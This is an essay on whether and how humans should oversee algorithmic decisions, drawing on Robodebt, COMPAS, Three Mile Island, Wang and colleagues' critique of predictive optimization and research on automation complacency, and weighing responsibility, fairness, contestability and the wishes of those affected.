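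Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution, rather than having governments stop using algorithms or let them run alone. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. It would then publish this justification, which the public would have to review and approve through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. If the algorithm violates basic rights or is unreliable, adding a reviewer wouldn't make it acceptable.

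Under this proposal, the department behind Robodebt would have had to publish its finding that averaged debts nearly always differed from manual ones, or conceal it from the public as well as from Cabinet. Had it published the finding, welfare groups and lawyers would have seen in 2015 what the press discovered at the end of 2016. A dishonest agency could still submit a misleading justification, so somebody independent would need access to the underlying data. The remedy is also limited in scope, because Green wrote about governments, and a public vote on each algorithm that Uber or an insurer adopts doesn't seem practical.

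His standard of evidence may be hard to meet at first, because an agency can't show that its own staff oversee an algorithm well until they have used it. A small randomised trial, or a test on old cases with known errors, would be a sensible way to find out before wider use.

### Review as a way to object

A human reviewer can do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person may have in an algorithmic decision, including correcting mistakes, explaining the decision, slowing it down, keeping things running when the software fails, and taking responsibility. They criticise lawmakers for adding a human without saying which role that person should fill, since someone who is good at one may be badly placed for another. An official who has to clear 200 files a day can't also explain each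 result to the person it affects. Some of the roles concern dignity and responsibility, and the case for those needs a moral argument rather than a test of accuracy.

The right to contest a decision is the strongest practical reply to Green. He defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so his evidence mostly concerns people who monitor outputs. A reviewer who hears an objection has an advantage over them, because the person affected can supply facts the algorithm didn't have. The man with a steady job for half the year can produce his payslips, and the driver can point out that the road was closed. Reviewers often discover broken-leg cases this way, without having to guess which files contain one.

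A right to object helps only the people who use it. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. If 10 of the people with wrong decisions object and reviewers correct nine of those decisions, 91 errors remain. A check of every case that caught only a third of the errors would remove 33, but reviewers would have to read all 1,000 files. If 50 of the people with wrong decisions objected and reviewers still corrected nine in ten, they would remove 45 errors, more than the full check, with much less work.

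Robodebt formally gave people a chance to correct the figures, and officials repeatedly defended averaging as a "last resort" for those who hadn't. But many of them never saw the letter, didn't understand what would happen if they confirmed their yearly income, or could no longer get payslips from a business that had closed. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency give people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before sending it for recovery, and that it not start or continue collecting a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it.

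## Responsibility, fairness and the wishes of those affected

A right to object helps to correct mistakes, but many people would want a person to answer for a serious decision even if it was correct. Their reasons are moral, so greater accuracy can't settle the matter. Some of these reasons favour letting officials overrule an algorithm as they see fit, and others count against it. Several support narrower measures, such as a hearing or a named person in charge.

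### Responsibility and the power to choose

A common argument for discretion goes like this:

1. Somebody should be responsible for every decision that seriously affects a person.
2. People are responsible for a decision only if they could have decided otherwise.
3. An official who must follow an algorithm can't decide otherwise.
4. Therefore, officials should be free to depart from the algorithm.

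The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone other than the official may be responsible. Even if the official at the counter could not have decided otherwise, the head of the agency could have bought a different algorithm, chosen a more lenient cut-off or switched the system off when complaints arrived.

People can probably also be responsible for a decision when they had no alternative. Suppose a rule obliges a judge to follow an algorithm that recommends jailing a man, but she agrees and would have jailed him anyway. It seems odd to excuse her completely, since the rule made no difference to what she did.

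Responsibility can mean deserving blame, but it can also mean having to explain a decision or pay for the damage. Blame plausibly requires control over the particular case, while an organisation can explain and pay without that control. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, answerable for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline answerable.

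Still, the people who adopt a rule can usually justify it only by how it works across many cases. They can't know that one particular person among 10,000 has a broken leg. Somebody close to the case has to be able to stop the decision and report the unusual fact to a person who can change the result. This power matters, but it is much narrower than a general freedom to prefer one's own judgement.

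Criminal sentencing may be a special case. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that condemning the offender is a valuable part of a sentence, and that using an algorithm threatens this value even if the algorithm only advises. It proposes a principle of "meaningful public control" over sentencing. The argument is a good reason for a person to pronounce the sentence and take responsibility for it, but a weaker reason for letting each judge choose its length, because a judge can also condemn a crime when the law fixes the penalty. The argument also doesn't extend to bail, because no court has yet convicted the defendant.

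### Moral crumple zones

Giving an official the final say can make it less fair who gets blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but jammed open, and water drained out. Replacement water couldn't get in because somebody had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water,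 so they inferred the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But designers had left out the gauge, managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and regulators had neglected valve maintenance. These people had more control over the conditions of the accident than the operators did, but received less of the blame.

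An official who reviews algorithmic decisions can end up in the same position. If she must clear 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. When a decision turns out badly, the record shows that she approved it, but not that she had no time to do anything else. Montgomery calls this "agency without authority". She may also be penalised for refusing to approve a decision. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, expect colleagues and managers to view departures from an algorithm with suspicion and demand extensive justification.

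Formal discretion is therefore not enough to make it fair to blame an official. She also needs time, access to the relevant facts and the ability to refuse without harming her career. An official who had all of these and still didn't read the file can't reasonably claim that she is being blamed for something she had little control over.

The opposite danger is that nobody accepts responsibility. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every company rejected him. He is suing Workday for discrimination, and in June 2026 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, though his claims remain unproven. Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions, but an employer could blame the software. Montgomery argues that software can't bear responsibility, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that designed,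 configured, bought and benefited from the tool.

That principle seems right, but it names so many people that each can still blame another, as the various bodies behind the recommendation in C.W.'s bail case could have done. It would help if an agency named in advance one person responsible for the data, one for the cut-off and one for each decision, and gave each the power to change what they are responsible for.

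### Attention to one person's circumstances

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant in Wisconsin objected to the use of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in his sentencing, partly because the score was based on how other people had behaved. His complaint reflects a widely appealing argument that an institution owes a person attention to his own circumstances, and a chance to describe them, before it imposes a serious burden on him. On this view, a human decision-maker must be free to depart from an algorithm because the algorithm uses only the facts that somebody chose to record.

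Part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because people also judge individuals by comparing them with others. A judge who releases a man because he has a steady job is relying on her beliefs about men with steady jobs. Treating him as an individual can mean considering everything relevant about him, which requires hearing his side of the story, but it can't mean ignoring what happened to similar people.

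An appeal could provide a hearing without letting anyone freely overrule the algorithm at the first decision. The algorithm would decide, and a person who disagreed could explain what it had missed to somebody with the power to change the result. This works well when a mistake is easy to reverse, as with a delayed tax refund, but badly when the first decision does most of the harm. Someone who wins an appeal after ten days in jail cannot get those days back and may have lost his job. In such cases the hearing has to take place before the first decision.

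A proper appeal is also expensive. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique of decisions based on machine-learning predictions, write that it requires giving people an explanation of the decision, the data about them, some details of the model and an accessible way to correct errors. None of the eight prominent systems they examined seemed to offer all this satisfactorily. They argue that the cost of doing so would cancel out much of the efficiency that developers promise. They also describe a Dutch welfare-fraud system that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many because of incorrect data they could not challenge. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

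One way to limit the cost is to let an algorithm approve cases but never refuse them. New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, planned such a system in 2018. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The software would accept straightforward claims immediately and pass the rest to staff, so no claim would be refused without human attention and staff could concentrate on the doubtful ones. The insurer bears the cost of claims that the software wrongly accepts. The same design would be riskier in a bail court, where a wrong release may harm other people, or where officials share out a fixed number of places, since approving one person means refusing another.

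A hearing also does little to resolve some complaints. COMPAS's fullest assessment asks whether a defendant's parents separated and whether relatives committed crimes. Defendants can tell the judge about their childhoods, but they could not have avoided a higher score on these questions by behaving differently. If it is wrong to punish people for such things, the remedy is to remove the questions from the algorithm. If the questions stayed and each judge were trusted to discount the answers, some defendants would still be punished for their parents' separation. Removing the questions may make a few more predictions wrong, and those who want them removed should accept that.

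### Treating like cases alike

Fairness is also one of the best arguments against discretion. If two people are alike in every relevant way, an institution should treat them alike. Officials with discretion disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, so some people will do worse only because of who happened to read their file. *Behavioral Scientist's Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire by Jason Collins, cites a finding that when pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.63.

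An algorithm gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data. How fair this consistency is depends on which facts are recorded, because cases with the same data may differ in ways that matter. For example, a man who missed court because he was in hospital and a man who fled may have identical records, and the algorithm would then treat them alike.

Algorithms can also treat like cases differently. Wang and colleagues cite research on models that predict missed court dates, which found that predictions for individuals were so uncertain that defendants with the same true risk could be placed in very different risk groups. The principle of treating like cases alike therefore doesn't automatically favour the algorithm, although it does count against an official who overrules the algorithm on a whim.

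Solove and Matsumi go further and defend some inconsistency, arguing that bias does less harm when it is inconsistent and that varied decisions may reflect real disagreement in society. The claim about harm could be true in lending. If one lender in ten wrongly refuses self-employed people, an applicant can go to the other nine, but if all ten use the same faulty algorithm, they will all refuse her. Mobley's complaint about Workday describes a fear of this kind. But the argument fails in court, because a defendant can't go to another judge. Whether he gets a biased judge is a matter of luck, and inconsistent bias is harder to prove than a fault in an algorithm that affects everyone.

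Consistency and individual treatment are compatible if officials give reasons that they would apply again. A judge who disregards a missed hearing because the defendant was in hospital should do the same for the next defendant with that reason, and so should her colleagues. Her exception then becomes part of a better rule. If she can't say when she would make it again, it is hard to see how she could justify it to a defendant who doesn't get it.

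### Aims that the prediction omits

An official may go against an accurate prediction because the decision has other purposes. Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-welfare tool.

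Two of the seven flaws they describe concern aims. One is that developers have to predict something measurable, which may be a poor substitute for what people care about. The health-care algorithm ImpactPro, for example, predicted patients' costs, although the aim was to find those with the greatest needs. Patients with poor access to care may cost little because they don't get treatment. The other flaw is that a correct prediction may not show what to do. An algorithm may be right that a student is likely to leave college, but extra tutoring won't keep him if he is leaving because he is moving to another city.

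They also imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Even if accidents fell at first, parents could no longer plan for the year their child would start to drive. An age limit is a cruder guide to risk, but everyone knows in advance when they will be allowed to drive. Letting examiners decide would not restore this predictability, because an examiner's opinion is as hard to foresee as a score.

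Solove and Matsumi point out that some decisions have no single correct answer for an algorithm to find. Either a defendant committed the crime or he didn't, but the right length of his sentence depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm may estimate his risk of reoffending without showing how much that risk should count. Similarly, a university may want consistent standards, exceptions for unusual talent and a balanced class, so the value of admitting a violinist depends on how many it has already admitted.

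These are good objections to treating a prediction as a decision, but they don't show that individual officials should resolve the conflict between aims. A legislature could decide, for instance, that the risk of reoffending may lengthen a sentence by no more than a fifth, and voters could dispute that limit. If each judge set their own limit, people convicted of the same crime would serve different terms because their judges disagreed about punishment. The case for discretion is stronger where nobody could have foreseen the conflict, or where the aim is mercy in a case that the general rule didn't anticipate.

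Wang and colleagues describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and they don't recommend free discretion. The alternatives they suggest include simple public categories, reforms that make the resource less scarce, and partial lotteries, which draw at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. By using a lottery for research grants, funders would openly admit that reviewers can't tell which of many good proposals will succeed. Wang and colleagues think a lottery would be unsuitable for bail.

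Wang and colleagues mainly conclude that predictive optimization systems should count as illegitimate until their developers justify them. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they conclude more mildly that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". They report evidence for all seven flaws in all eight systems, but some of it is partial and may come from a similar system or from their own analysis. Many of the flaws also affect people. An interviewer, for example, judges future performance from a poor substitute for it, and applicants learn to impress her. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, so the demand for justification ought to apply to the human process too.

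### Opaque algorithms and opaque people

Nobody can inspect the data a human learned from, and the reasons humans give may not be the real ones. Collins makes this point in a satire where algorithms have always made the decisions and institutions are starting to experiment with humans, whose minds are "black boxes". This is a reason to doubt the common argument that someone who loses freedom or income deserves an explanation, and that only a human decision-maker can give one.

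His evidence includes Michael Gazzaniga's research on a patient whose surgeons had separated the two hemispheres of his brain. The hemisphere that controls speech saw a chicken claw, and the other saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel, which went with the snow. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Ordinary people do something similar. In experiments, people hypnotised to feel disgust at arbitrary words later invented reasons for the moral judgements that the disgust had produced.

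This undermines the claim that a judge's explanation reveals why she decided as she did. But an explanation also helps others challenge the decision, even if it isn't a true account of her thoughts. If she writes that she detained a man because he had missed three hearings, his lawyer can argue against the detention by showing that he missed none, and a higher court can decide whether three missed hearings would have been enough to justify it.

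An algorithm can meet the same standard if the person affected can see the inputs and the weights. A points table meets it better than most judges do, but a secret commercial score meets it less well. Behavioral Scientist's satire is more persuasive about simple, published formulas than about a complex model whose developer refuses to describe it.

### When people can safely rely on an algorithm

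The arguments so far assume that an official with discretion will use it. Solove and Matsumi cite a 2019 paper by John Zerilli and colleagues on the "control problem", the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to become complacent and rely on it too much. The problem "seems to afflict experts as much as novices", and training does little to reduce it.

The problem is worst with algorithms that are usually right, because a supervisor who rarely sees a mistake stops looking for one. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, in high-stakes decisions, an algorithm should generally not replace a person unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a competent expert. If it meets that standard, it matters much less if people approve its answers without thinking. If it doesn't, they prefer to divide the work so that software handles only the parts it does almost perfectly and people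 have something demanding to do. They make a cautious exception for plainly imperfect tools, such as some risk scores, which may add useful information without making people too trusting.

A more accurate algorithm can be safer even if it makes its reviewers complacent. Suppose one algorithm makes 20 errors in 100 cases and an alert reviewer catches half of them, leaving ten. Another makes five errors in 100 cases and a complacent reviewer catches one in ten of them, leaving 4.5 on average. The second arrangement is much better, provided neither reviewer changes correct answers to wrong ones. Complacency is a reason to judge an algorithm by how well it performs without a reviewer.

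### What the people affected want

Defenders of human decisions often appeal to what people want. Most participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, for example, wanted a person to monitor important algorithms, although the human monitors in the experiment made the predictions slightly worse. This suggests that people can want a human check without evidence that it works. The participants were also not facing decisions about their own lives.

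To find out how much the people affected value human involvement, researchers would have to ask them what they would give up for it. Someone who says she prefers a human official may simply assume that the official makes fewer mistakes. Researchers would learn more by asking her to choose between an official who wrongly refuses 12% of claims and an algorithm that wrongly refuses 10%. If she still chose the official, she would be accepting two extra errors per 100 claims for the sake of something else, perhaps a chance to be heard. The timing of the question also matters, because a defendant who already knows his risk score has good reason to prefer the algorithm if his score is the lowest and a judge if it is the highest.

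People's preferences matter most when they bear the consequences themselves. If benefit claimants would rather wait an extra week and speak to someone, an agency has a good reason to offer that choice. It has less reason to let people suspected of fraud choose their own investigator. In bail decisions, a defendant's wish for a lenient judge has to be weighed against the wishes of people he might harm, and in child protection the parents' wishes may conflict with the child's safety. Majority support also doesn't make it fair to treat a minority worse, or correct a reviewer's inaccuracy.

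The value of consent depends on the alternatives. Wang and colleagues demand a stronger justification when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe and when a decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. By these standards, jailing someone before trial needs much more justification than showing them a holiday advertisement. Hiring falls in between, since applicants can usually try another employer, but that freedom means less if most employers use the same software.

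Approval also means little if it rests on false information. Wang and colleagues argue that the public has accepted predictive systems because developers claimed they were accurate, fair and efficient, so institutions cannot use that acceptance as a justification if the claims are untrue. Similarly, people who accept an automated decision because a person has checked it have not agreed to a check that lasts two and a half minutes and almost never changes the result.
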